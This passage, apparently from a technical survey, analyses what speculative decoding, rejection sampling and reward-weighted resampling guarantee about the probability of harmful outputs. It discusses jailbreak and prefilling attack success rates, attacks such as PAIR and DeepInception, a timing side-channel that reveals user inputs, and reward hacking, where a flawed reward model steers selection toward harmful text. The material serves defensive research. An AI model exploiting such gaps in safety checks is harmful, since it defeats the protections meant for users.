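Texts can't be compared directly at temperatures above zero, because even a correct system gives different answers each time. Kadadekar thinks a leak would be most likely at these temperatures, and in April 2025 the vLLM developer WoosukKwon (2025) reported a bug in vLLM's main branch that occurred there. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation describes tests of whether the sampler converges as it should, and makes the same allowance for rounding as Chen and colleagues. Such tests can catch a wrong formula, but not a small distortion in the probability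 of a rare event.

A draft model can also have effects outside the text, and s(H) = p(H) doesn't cover these effects. *Mistletoe* (2026) describes an attack that makes the draft and target models disagree, which slows generation but leaves the final response largely the same. The pattern of accepted tokens also affects timing, and Kadadekar cites work by Wei and colleagues in which an observer used this timing to identify users' inputs.

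### Mixing in a safer small model

Some researchers want the decoder to be safer than the large model, and for that they have to change what the acceptance rule enforces. Wang and colleagues start from a small model that already has the safety property they want. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to recover even when a response has begun harmfully, and used it both as the draft model and as a safety expert. (For Llama 3.1 they used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead.)

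The new target is a composite of the two models. With p for the large model and q for the small one, each candidate token gets the score

p(x) + α · (q(x) − p(x)).

In the earlier example, "Sorry" had probability 0.35 under p and 0.95 under q, so its score is 0.53 when α = 0.3 and 0.83 when α = 0.8. A high α makes the system safer but gives more weight to a much less capable model. Wang and colleagues found that no fixed α worked well for both safety and mathematics problems, so their system switches between two modes.

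It uses the match ratio to decide when to switch. This ratio is the share of recent tokens that the small model drafted and the composite accepted. Both models tend to answer a harmless question, so the ratio is high. On a jailbreak prompt, the large model tends to comply while the small one refuses, so the ratio falls. The system computes the ratio for every seven tokens and compares it with a threshold that starts at 0.6. If five of the first seven tokens match, it stays in the mode that favours usefulness. If only four match, it switches to the mode that favours safety. The pseudocode in the appendix reverses this comparison by mistake. The threshold falls for as long as the mode stays the same, because the two models agree more as a text gets longer.

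The modes also differ in which tokens they consider. The usefulness mode takes tokens that rank highly in both models, and falls back on the large model if that model's top tokens are missing. The safety mode merges the top ten tokens from each model. Without merging, the system could discard a refusal because the large model ranked it too low.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* proves nothing about how often the composite produces harm. An exact acceptance rule could make the output match the composite at each step, but the probability of harm would then be the composite's own p(H), which would still have to be established. If the system samples at random, the text so far doesn't determine a single next-token distribution, because the same seven tokens could lead to different modes depending on how many were accepted drafts and how many were replacements. Wang and colleagues avoided this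 complication in their experiments by always taking the highest-scoring token.

The table shows encouraging results for prefilling attacks with 20 harmful tokens and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Large model | Attack success, alone | Attack success, with switching | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 34.2% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama2-13b | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
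| Vicuna-7b | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama3.1-8b | 49.8% | 5.9% | 81.8% | 75.2% |

The method also made the first three models 8% to 29% faster per token. On Llama2-7b, wrongful refusals of harmless but sensitive questions rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, as judged by another language model. The method protected less consistently against other attacks. PAIR, which uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another, succeeded against Vicuna 80% of the time without a defence and 18% with this method. SafeDecoding, an earlier defence that fine-tunes a copy of the large model itself, reduced that rate to 4%.

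### Adding a safety head to the verifier

SafeSpec (Xu et al., ICML 2026) checks whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. The large model scores each drafted step for quality, as in SpecReason. A small added network called the safety head takes the large model's internal state at the end of the step and outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. For Qwen3-32B, the head has about 13 million parameters, so it adds almost no computation.

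If a step scores at least 0.4 for safety and gets the top quality grade, the system keeps it. If the step is safe but poor, the large model rewrites it. If the safety score is below 0.4, the system deletes the step and inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary. The draft model then writes 20 alternatives, and the one with the highest safety score goes into the response.

Xu and colleagues describe this recovery path as providing a "safety guarantee", but they derive only one formula. If each alternative independently has probability p_safe of passing the head's threshold, then the chance that at least one of K alternatives passes is

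1 − (1 − p_safe)^K.

With p_safe = 0.1 and K = 20, the formula gives an 88% chance that a batch contains at least one safe alternative. But "safe" here means only that the head gave a high enough score, and the same formula applies to the head's mistakes. If 1% of alternatives are harmful texts that the head rates above everything else, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, in which case the system will choose it. The formula therefore gives no bound on s(H) without the head's error rate on the alternatives it is likely to score.

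In the experiments, attack success fell from 65% to 7% on Qwen3-32B and from 51% to 7% on the DeepSeek model. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 1% to 10% and from 3% to 12%, respectively. On ordinary problems the system ran about twice as fast as Qwen3-32B alone, but under attack it was 13% slower because it repeatedly had to go back.

Much of the drop in attack success came from the reminder. Without it, attack success on Qwen3-32B was 44%, even with 20 alternatives to choose from. With the reminder but only one alternative, it was 27%. Xu and colleagues also tried having the system refuse as soon as the head flagged a step. Attack success fell to 1%, but the system refused 73% of the harmless questions, so the head evidently raises many false alarms.

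The safety head was trained on labels from another safety classifier, using harmful requests both plain and rewritten with DeepInception, one of the seven attacks in the test. The test used different requests, and the system also did well against the other six attacks, which succeeded between 1% and 13% of the time on Qwen3-32B. But all seven were existing attacks, and none was designed to fool the safety head.

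## Rejection sampling and vetoes that only discard drafts

After a rejection, speculative sampling draws from the residual distribution, which requires the verifier's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Many safety checks, such as classifiers and lists of banned words, can't supply these probabilities. They can only accept or reject the token they are given, and after a rejection the system must either sample another token from the draft model or stop. The guarantee such a check provides depends on how often it rejects tokens and what the system does next.

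### Classical rejection sampling

Discarding alone can correct a distribution exactly. *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (von Neumann, 1951) gives a method for getting fair results from a biased coin. The method tosses the coin twice, starts again if the two tosses match, and otherwise reports the first toss. The result is fair because heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads. The method takes at least four tosses on average.

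The same paper gives a more general method, now called rejection sampling. Von Neumann drew his candidates from a uniform distribution, and Devroye (2006), in *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation*, states the version that works with any draft distribution. Choose a number M at least as large as the largest ratio p(x)/q(x). Draft a token x from q and accept it with probability

p(x) / (M · q(x)).

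After a rejection, the system drafts again and repeats the test. The probability of drafting and accepting x in one attempt is q(x) · p(x)/(M·q(x)) = p(x)/M. This is the verifier's probability p(x) divided by the same M for every token, so the accepted tokens have exactly the verifier's distribution. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/M, so the system needs M drafts per accepted token on average.

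In the A, B, C example the ratios p/q are 0.5, 1 and 4, so M is 4. The test accepts one drafted A in eight, one drafted B in four, and every drafted C. An attempt therefore yields A with probability 0.075, B with 0.075 and C with 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.25, gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which matches p.

So classical rejection sampling discards, on average, three drafts for every token it emits. Speculative sampling needs only one draft and at most one correction. Leviathan and colleagues also consider a hybrid that applies the classical test once and, if the draft fails, draws from p. Its output follows p exactly, because the accepted tokens are already distributed according to p. But it keeps only 25% of drafts, while speculative sampling keeps 70%.

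The expected number of drafts needed depends on the largest ratio of target probability to draft probability. If the draft model gave C a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, M would rise to 400. If it never proposed C, perhaps because a truncation rule had removed it, M would be infinite, and discarding drafts could never produce a C. Speculative sampling would still be exact, because its residual draw can supply tokens that the draft model never proposes.

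A cleverer way of choosing among drafts doesn't remove this limit. With four drafts, C is missing 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so no selection rule could emit it more than 34% of the time, and reaching 40% takes at least five drafts. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study the general problem and show that exact sampling can be impossible without a finite M. If the KL divergence of the target from the draft distribution is finite, a modified rejection sampler can still come as close to the target as desired in total variation, but the number of drafts may grow exponentially with the divergence divided by the permitted error. If only the total variation distance between the two distributions is bounded, no number of drafts is sure to be enough.

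### Redrafting with a smaller M

A designer may not know the largest ratio, or may not want to pay for M drafts per token. With a smaller M, the formula p/(Mq) exceeds 1 for some tokens, and the obvious fix is to cap it:

accept x with probability min(1, p(x)/(M · q(x))), and redraft after a rejection.

One attempt now drafts and accepts x with probability

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/(M·q(x))) = min(p(x), M·q(x)) / M.

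Redrafting until a draft passes rescales these numbers to sum to 1, so the output distribution is proportional to min(p(x), M·q(x)). Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) prove this result in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, writing β for M. They call the method quasi rejection sampling and use it on whole texts.

In the example, M works as a dial between the draft model and the verifier.

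| M | Drafts accepted | A | B | C | Largest ratio to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

At M = 0.5, every draft passes, so the output follows the draft distribution q. M = 1 is speculative sampling without the residual draw. It discards 30% of the drafts but reduces the output's total variation distance from the verifier only from 0.30 to 0.26.

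Eikema and colleagues bound this distance by the total probability that p gives to tokens whose ratio exceeds M. The bound is loose here. At both M = 1 and M = 2, only C's ratio exceeds M, so the bound is 0.4, while the true distances are 0.26 and 0.15. The bound can be small even when no finite M would make the method exact. In one of their tests, the draft and target were Poisson distributions (a standard model of random counts) with averages of 10 and 11. The ratio between them has no upper limit, but the method came within 0.0001 of the target while accepting a quarter of the drafts.

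For rare harms, the last column of the table matters more. Let Z be the sum of min(p, M·q) over all tokens. Since min(p, M·q) is at most p, the output probability of any token x is at most p(x)/Z. At M = 1, Z is the overlap, 0.7, so no token is more than 1.43 times as likely as under the verifier. Vyas and colleagues prove an equivalent bound for complete outputs. They accept a draft with probability min(1, 2^k · p/q), which is the capped rule with M = 2^(−k), and show that each output's probability is at most its probability under the trusted model times 2^k divided by the acceptance rate.

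A factor of 1.43 is about half a bit, which would be a very good guarantee for a whole response. A token-level system, however, incurs the factor at every position. The next step is a fresh calculation rather than a quoted theorem. If the overlap is 0.7 at each of T positions, multiplying the bounds gives

s(x₁…x_T) ≤ p(x₁…x_T) / 0.7^T.

For 100 tokens, the factor 1/0.7^100 is about 3 × 10^15. The bound on s(H) is therefore above 1, and rules nothing out, unless the verifier's own probability of harm is below about 3 in 10^16.

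The output really can drift that far, so this isn't only a weakness of the proof. Suppose the example's probabilities hold at every position, C stands for a cautious choice of words, and a 100-token response counts as harmful if it contains at most 25 C's. The verifier uses C 40 times on average, and about 0.1% of its responses are harmful. With M = 1, the redrafting system never makes a token more than 1.43 times as likely as the verifier does, but it uses C only 14 times on average, and more than 99% of its responses are harmful.

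Raising M has limited benefit. At M = 2, the factor over 100 tokens is still about 5 billion. At M = 3.9, it falls to 2.7, but the system then accepts only 25.4% of drafts, compared with 25% for exact rejection sampling.

### Yes-or-no vetoes

A ratio test still needs the verifier's probability for the drafted token. Many practical checks give only a verdict: a grammar permits the token or it doesn't, or a safety classifier passes it or flags it. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, analyse such checks for tasks like writing valid database queries. Here let Z be the total probability that the draft model gives to permitted tokens. If the system redrafts until a token passes, the output is

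s(x) = q(x)/Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other.

This is the draft distribution restricted to the permitted tokens. The average number of drafts is 1/Z. If the veto bans A in the example, Z is 0.4, so the system needs 2.5 drafts on average. It returns B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, the same ratio as in the draft model.

Lipkin and colleagues speed this up by removing each refused token from the draft distribution, so the system never draws the same one twice. With A banned, the average number of drafts falls from 2.5 to 1.6, and the output distribution stays the same. This can greatly reduce the work when permitted tokens are rare, since the alternative is to check every token in a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries.

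The formula for s(x) does not include the verifier's distribution p, so the bound that follows at each step, s(H) ≤ q(H)/Z, depends on the weak draft model's probability of harm. Suppose the draft model proposes some harmful token 5% of the time, while a strong model would write it once in a million times. If a veto rejects other bad tokens that make up 20% of the draft model's probability but misses this one, the system emits the harmful token 0.05/0.8 = 6.25% of the time. The veto makes the harmful token more common because the probability of the rejected tokens goes to the tokens that pass. This would be true even if the strong model were the one giving these verdicts, because the low probability it assigns to the harmful token would not enter the calculation.

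With simple redrafting, 1/Z is both the average number of drafts and the factor by which each surviving token's probability rises, so an operator can estimate that factor at a given point by counting drafts. Filtering token by token can distort the distribution of whole texts, so Lipkin and colleagues use the count to detect when a text has reached a point with few permitted continuations.

A verdict can be tied to p if it comes from comparing probabilities. One algorithm from Vyas and colleagues accepts an output only if q(x)/p(x) is at most 2^k. Applied to single tokens with k = 0, it always rejects A, because the draft model proposes A twice as often as the verifier would. The output probabilities are again 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, but now each token's probability is guaranteed to be at most its probability under p times 2^k divided by the acceptance rate, a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 here.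 B reaches that limit. At the same setting, the capped ratio rule lowers the factor to 1.43, because it rejects only half of the A's and so has less probability to redistribute.

Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k to the median of the log ratio over drafts, so that half of them pass. This acceptance rate adds one bit to the bound. That is a small addition when the system checks a complete output once, but a system that did the same at each of 100 tokens would add 100 bits.

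### Ending the response at the first rejection

All of this inflation comes from redrafting. A system can avoid it by returning nothing once a token fails. *FreoStream* (2026) describes a guardrail that works roughly this way. It labels each new token safe or unsafe, based on the user's request and the text so far, and blocks generation at the first unsafe label.

With a yes-or-no check, a response that passes at every position keeps the probability the draft model gave it, and every other complete response has probability zero. So s(H) ≤ q(H), without the factor 1/Z. But the guarantee still concerns the weak model, and a single false alarm now blocks the whole response. If the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, independently of one another, it blocks 63% of harmless 100-token responses. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that token-level guardrails produce frequent false positives because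 they judge fragments of meaning.

The guarantee is much better if the check is the ratio test from speculative sampling. Draft each token from q, accept it with probability min(1, p/q), and abandon the response at the first rejection. The bound for this scheme is again a direct calculation. The system completes a particular response only if the draft model proposes every one of its tokens and every one passes, so

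s(x₁…x_T) = ∏ₜ min( p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ≤ p(x₁…x_T).

No complete response is more likely under the sampling distribution s than under the verifier's distribution p. Summing over any set H of responses gives s(H) ≤ p(H), so the bound covers all harms at once, including sequence-level ones. The loss is zero bits at any response length.

The same product is also at most q(x₁…x_T), so s(H) ≤ q(H), and a harm that is rare under either model stays rare. In the earlier jailbreak example, the verifier opens with "Sure" 65% of the time and the safety-trained draft model does so 5% of the time. The stopping rule opens with "Sure" 5% of the time and "Sorry" 35% of the time, and returns nothing the other 60%.

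The bound covers complete responses, so the system has to withhold the text until the last token has passed. Suppose the verifier would write "You can take these two drugs together unless you have a heart condition". If the system streams tokens as it accepts them and "unless" fails, the user is left with dangerous advice that the verifier would never have given without the exception. SentGuard avoids cuts in the middle of a sentence by buffering text and releasing only sentences that have passed its check. A cut between sentences could still drop a warning that was due in the next one.

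The larger problem is that this method discards almost every draft. With an overlap of 0.7 at every position, a 100-token response is accepted with probability 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10^16. The average attempt ends after two or three accepted tokens. Real pairs of models don't do much better. Leviathan and colleagues mostly measured overlaps between 0.5 and 0.9 for draft models about a hundred times smaller than the verifier. Their closest pair, a 6-million-parameter model drafting for one with 97 million, had an average overlap of 0.89. If that held at every position, about one 100-token response in 115,000 would be accepted. For half to be accepted, the overlap would have to be 0.993.

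The system could start again after each failure. Each attempt produces a given response with probability at most p(x), so with up to R attempts the bound becomes s(H) ≤ R · p(H). Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a bound of this form for a scheme that accepts or refuses whole responses, and they too warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with length. In the example, a few retries would loosen the bound by only a small factor, but they would almost certainly all fail. A system that kept trying until it had an answer would need about 3 × 10^15 attempts on average, and its answers would have exactly the same distribution as those from redrafting single tokens at M = 1.

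## Importance weighting towards a reward-adjusted distribution

Rejection sampling tests drafts one at a time and discards most of them. Importance weighting draws several drafts and picks one at random, with probabilities that correct for the draft model's biases. It always returns a draft, but its output approaches the intended distribution only as the number of drafts grows.

Researchers mostly use importance weighting to target a better distribution than the verifier's own. They add a reward model, a neural network that scores responses and is usually trained on human preferences or checked solutions. The target distribution combines the verifier's probabilities with the reward model's scores.

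### The reward-tilted distribution

Let r(x) be the reward model's score for a text x. A system that simply searched for the highest-scoring text would tend to find the reward model's mistakes. The usual compromise is to look for the distribution s that maximises

(average of r under s) − (1/β) · KL(s‖p).

The second term penalizes moving away from the verifier's distribution p, and a larger β makes the penalty smaller. This section uses natural logarithms, so KL divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

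To find the solution, multiply by β and write everything as one sum:

Σ s(x) · [βr(x) − ln(s(x)/p(x))] = −Σ s(x) · ln( s(x) / (p(x)·e^(βr(x))) ).

The quantity p(x)·e^(βr(x)) becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its total, Z. Call that distribution p*:

p*(x) = p(x) · e^(βr(x)) / Z.

The objective is then ln Z − KL(s‖p*). Z does not depend on s, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at s = p*, the reward-tilted distribution.

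Suppose C is the harmful response in the A, B, C example, the reward is 0 for C and 1 for A and B, and e^β = 8. Tilting divides the odds of C by 8, so its probability falls from 40% to about 8%.

| Token | Draft q | Verifier p | Reward | Tilted p* | Weight p·e^(βr)/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.46 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.46 | 8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 4 |

p* is easy to compute directly for three tokens, but for whole texts, Z is a sum over too many possibilities to compute. A system therefore has to sample from p* without knowing Z.

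### Importance resampling

Importance resampling does this by drawing N candidates from the draft model, giving each the weight in the last column, and picking one with probability proportional to its weight. Dividing every weight by Z wouldn't change their proportions, so the system can leave Z out. The example produces the following output.

| N | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
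| 2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

With only one candidate to choose from, the output follows the draft distribution q. As the number of candidates N grows, they represent q more accurately, and choosing among them by weight gives an output distribution that approaches p*.

If the candidates come from the verifier itself, the weight is just e^(βr). Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, analyse this version. It softens ordinary best-of-n sampling, which always takes the highest-scoring candidate. They prove that

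KL(p*‖s) ≤ ln(1 + V/N),

where V is the relative variance of the weights, meaning their variance divided by the square of their average. The same bound holds for drafts from q with the weights above, as long as q can produce every text that p can. With V = 50, it allows an error of 1.42 nats at N = 16 and 0.05 nats at N = 1000.

Verdun and colleagues also argue that the error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/N. The example seems to contradict this, since going from 2 candidates to 10 cuts the actual divergence from 0.0175 to 0.0007 nats, a factor of more than 20. The divergence falls this quickly because each token's probability is off by a relative amount of order 1/N, and KL divergence grows with the square of small errors. The upper bound is still valid, but it can be much larger than the actual divergence.

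The bound is also in the less useful direction for safety, because it averages over the target's outputs. It mainly guards against s leaving out texts that p* would produce, and only weakly against s producing extra ones. By Pinsker's inequality, a bound of 0.05 nats limits the additional probability of harm to about 16 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one in a million with this bound would take about 25 trillion candidates at V = 50.

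### Why whole responses are hard

V can become very large when each candidate is a whole response. If we ignore the reward and consider only the ratio p/q, its average over drafts is 1, so V equals its second moment (the average of its square) minus 1. If the tokens are independent, the second moment for the whole response is the product of the second moments for the individual tokens.

Suppose the second moment is 1.1 per token, which is roughly its value when the draft model splits probability evenly between two tokens and the verifier would split it 66 to 34. Over 100 tokens, the second moment grows to 1.1^100, or about 14,000. The error bound at N = 16 is then 6.8 nats, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 270,000 complete responses. The A, B, C example has a second moment of 2.05, which grows to about 10^31 over 100 tokens.

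The obvious remedy is to choose between shorter pieces. Verdun and colleagues study a case where this works perfectly: the tokens are independent and the reward is an average of separate scores for each. Tilting every token on its own then gives exactly the same distribution as tilting the whole text, and sampling N candidates per token is far more efficient than sampling N whole texts. They are frank that language models satisfy neither assumption. (Sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights a population of unfinished texts as they grow, tries to manage without them.)

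### Guided Speculative Inference

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply importance resampling to reasoning steps. A step is a stretch of text that ends in a blank line. Their reward is a process reward model, which can score an unfinished solution. Each round works like this:

1. The small model writes N candidates for the next step.
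2. The large model computes the probability of each candidate in a single pass, without writing anything itself.
3. The system corrects each reward to r̃ = r + (1/β)·ln(p/q), and picks a candidate in proportion to e^(βr̃). This is the weight p·e^(βr)/q again.
4. If the chosen candidate has r̃ of at least 0.5, the system keeps it.
5. Otherwise the large model writes N candidates of its own, and the system picks one in proportion to e^(βr).

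Geuter and colleagues set β to 20, with rewards between 0 and 1. A chosen step with a reward of 0.9 therefore passes if its probability under the large model is at least 1/3000 of its probability under the small model. A step with a reward of 0.4 passes only if it is more than seven times as likely under the large model.

The main theorem covers a single step without the fallback in step 5. It assumes that p/q has a finite maximum. That is reasonable at positive temperature with a cap on length, but a truncation rule on the draft model could break it. The theorem then guarantees KL(p*‖s) ≤ ε if

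N ≥ [ (χ² + 1) · e^(2βR) − 1 ] / (e^ε − 1),

where R is the largest possible reward and χ² + 1 is the second moment of p/q.

At the settings in the paper, e^(2βR) is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. Even if the two models were identical, the theorem would require more than 4 × 10^18 candidates for an error of 0.05 nats, but the experiments used at most 256. Much of this requirement is due to the proof assuming worst-case rewards, and far fewer candidates would be enough if their scores were similar. Still, a user can't determine from the theorem how close the deployed system is to its target.

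The fallback adds its own bias, for the same reason that drawing replacements from p breaks speculative sampling. Suppose 20% of p* lies below the threshold. With unlimited candidates, the system rejects 20% of its choices and replaces them with fresh draws from all of p*, so steps below the threshold end up with 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the probability instead of 20%. No step becomes more than twice as likely as under p*, so the distortion is fairly mild, and it favours high scores.

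A second theorem covers the full algorithm, but it concerns reward rather than the distribution. It bounds how far the average *true* reward can fall short of what p* would achieve, and the bound shrinks as 1/√N. The theorem assumes, among other things, that steps above the threshold really are better on average.

The tests used five mathematics and science benchmarks and two pairs of Qwen models, one with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the other with 1.7 and 14 billion. The method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone. It came close to soft best-of-n with the large model and beat it on some benchmarks. With the second pair and 16 candidates, it produced 51% more steps per second than the large model, and its accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. It also needed slightly more steps per problem, so it reduced total time by at most 28%.

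Removing the fallback clearly lowered accuracy, although the gap narrowed as N grew. The system kept 77% to 92% of the drafted steps. Some rejected steps were correct but worded differently from how the large model would have written them.

### Several draft models

The coverage assumption fails if the draft model cannot generate some text that the verifier can. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) relaxes this assumption by drafting with several small models. For any text the verifier can generate, at least one of these models must be able to generate it too.

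Their preferred weight, the balance heuristic, treats every candidate as if it came from q, the average of the draft models' distributions. Suppose one draft model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another with 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Neither matches the verifier's distribution p on its own, but their average is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which is exactly p. The correction p/q is then 1 for every candidate, so the weight depends only on the reward.

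Rowan and Khisti prove that this choice minimises their upper bound on the KL divergence, but stress that it may not minimise the divergence itself. The bound still contains the factor e^(2βR). In tests with three 1.5-billion-parameter draft models, a step took 3% to 10% longer than with one draft model and the same total number of candidates. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, accuracy with 48 candidates was 52% for three draft models and 44% for one. With 192 candidates, the two figures were reversed. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so neither method is clearly better.

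### Accepting steps by reward alone

Guided Speculative Inference grew out of a simpler method. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, have the small model write one step, keep it if the process reward model scores it above a threshold, and otherwise have the large model write the step. The large model's probabilities play no part in the decision. The output is

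s(x) = ω(x) · q(x) + ν · p(x),

where ω(x) is 1 if the step passes and 0 if it fails, and ν is the overall rejection rate. If A and B pass in the example and C fails, ν is 0.1 and the output is 0.63, 0.33 and 0.04. This is close to the draft distribution with C removed.

Liao and colleagues introduce the bias on purpose, because exact speculative sampling discards good steps to which the large model assigns low probability. They prove that a threshold maximizes expected reward for a given number of calls to the large model. Their system used up to 4.4 times less computation than the large model alone.

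The guarantee is weak, however. If the large model's expected reward is at least as high as the small model's, then the combined system's is too. Geuter and colleagues point out that this can hold without any improvement over the small model, and that it does not constrain the output distribution. In their tests, the method accepted 95% to 98% of drafted steps and was about as accurate as the small model with soft best-of-n.

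As with yes-or-no vetoes, a harmful step that the reward model misses appears in the output at least as often as the small model generates it, however rare it is under the large model. Guided Speculative Inference reduces this problem by correcting the weight. If the small model is 50,000 times as likely as the large model to generate the step, the correction divides the step's odds by 50,000. But at β = 20, a reward 0.54 higher than its competitors' would cancel this protection.

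### An aligned draft model and an unaligned verifier

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, reverse the usual arrangement by training the small draft model on human preferences and leaving the large model unaligned, since small models take little compute to train. Ordinary speculative sampling would cancel the effect of that training. It would also be slow, because aligning the draft model lowers its acceptance rate, which fell from 33% to 8% for a 125-million-parameter model.

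The method uses the small model's change in behaviour as a stand-in for the reward, so it needs no reward model while it runs. Let q₀ be the small model before preference training and qᵣ the same model afterwards. If training has multiplied each probability by e^(βr), then the ratio of the large model's tilted distribution p* to qᵣ should equal p/q₀. The system therefore drafts from qᵣ, accepts with probability min(1, p/q₀), and after a rejection samples in proportion to qᵣ · max(0, p/q₀ − 1).

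Li and colleagues' proof that the output distribution is exactly p* leaves out the normalising constants. Tilting q₀ and tilting p generally give different totals, Z_q and Z_p, so the correct acceptance ratio is (p/q₀) · (Z_q/Z_p). In the A, B, C example, with q as the small model before training, Z_q is 7.3 and Z_p is 5.2. The published rule emits the harmful C 34% of the time, compared with 8% under p*. The small model after training would write C only 1.4% of the time, but the rule replaces rejected A's with C's. For the rule to be exact over whole responses, the constants would have to match after every possible beginning.

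The proof also assumes that preference training has tilted the small model perfectly, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check. Both of the OPT draft models they trained scored lower on a separate "gold" reward model after preference training than before.

The results are also hard to interpret. With OPT-6.7B as the large model, the method averaged a gold reward of 3.88, compared with 3.21 for the large model alone and 3.28 for the best of five responses, and it ran 2.9 times faster than best-of-five. But ordinary speculative sampling scored 2.00 in the same comparison, although it should have matched the large model's 3.21. This unexplained gap is larger than the gain from the new method, and the scores come from a single run. On Llama-3-8B, the method scored 6.14, below the 6.37 for the best of ten responses, but ran 5.4 times faster.

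### When the reward model is wrong

All of these guarantees take the reward model's scores as given, so a system can match p* perfectly and still be dangerous if the scores are wrong. Optimising a flawed score until the outputs get worse by the true standard is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the tendency towards it as inevitable under current methods of training and evaluation.

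Suppose one response in 1000 from the verifier is harmful but gets a reward of 0.9, and all the others get 0.5. At β = 20, the harmful response has e^8, or about 3000, times the weight of any other, so p* produces harm 75% of the time. Drawing more candidates increases the rate of harm because it brings the system closer to p*. The system produces harm 1.6% of the time with N = 16 candidates and about half the time with N = 1000.

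A small N provides some protection that doesn't depend on the reward model. The output is always one of the N candidates, so it can be harmful only if at least one candidate is. If the candidates come from the verifier, s(H) ≤ N · p(H) for every harmful event H, however bad the scores are. Choosing among 16 candidates therefore weakens the guarantee by up to four bits. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly observes that best-of-n already stays close to the original model unless N grows exponentially. But a system that picks among 16 candidates at each of ten reasoning steps could lose up to 40 bits.

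Several papers from 2026 change the selection rule instead. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares exponential weights with linear ones. In tests with up to 1024 candidates, soft best-of-n, which uses exponential weights, typically improved at first and then got worse by the true measure while its proxy reward kept rising. Linear weights avoided the decline but stopped improving early. A linear rule of this kind, with weight 1 + βr, would reduce the harm rate in the example from 75% to 0.17%. But it would be much worse at suppressing harmful texts that the reward model scores low. A harmful text with a reward of 0 would have 1/11 the weight of a text with a reward of 0.5, compared with 1/22,000 under exponential weights.

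Hsu and colleagues therefore move between the two rules prompt by prompt. They use the top scores to estimate how densely the rewards cluster near the maximum, and choose more cautious weights when the cluster is dense. This method reached higher true rewards than the linear rule, without the later decline. The estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and many systems would draw fewer than that.

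Other proposals are more conservative. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) caps the reward any one token can receive. Without a cap, stronger steering raised the average reward, but the share of answers GPT-4 judged at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. A tight enough cap prevented this drop. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking, though the paper notes that this variant may be too cautious in practice.

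The most direct response is to check the reward model against known answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses 200 questions with known answers to set the weight of each model in a group, and it allows negative weights. One experiment used a reward model made to be wrong more often than random guessing, and the calibrated system learned to count a high score from it as evidence against an answer. On school mathematics problems, calibration raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model from 44% to 60%, or 63% when the system always took the top-scoring candidate. Best-of-n reached 59%. A program can check the answers to these tasks, and the method has not been tested on safety.

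Adding a separate safety filter helps less than the filter's catch rate suggests. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that first discard candidates a safety model flags and then choose by reward. Harmful texts that the safety model misses remain candidates, and errors in the reward model can then cause them to be chosen. In the example above, a filter that caught 90% of the harmful responses with no false alarms would leave one harmful response in 10,000, but the tilted distribution would still produce harm 23% of the time.

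## Relaxed acceptance rules and the bias they admit

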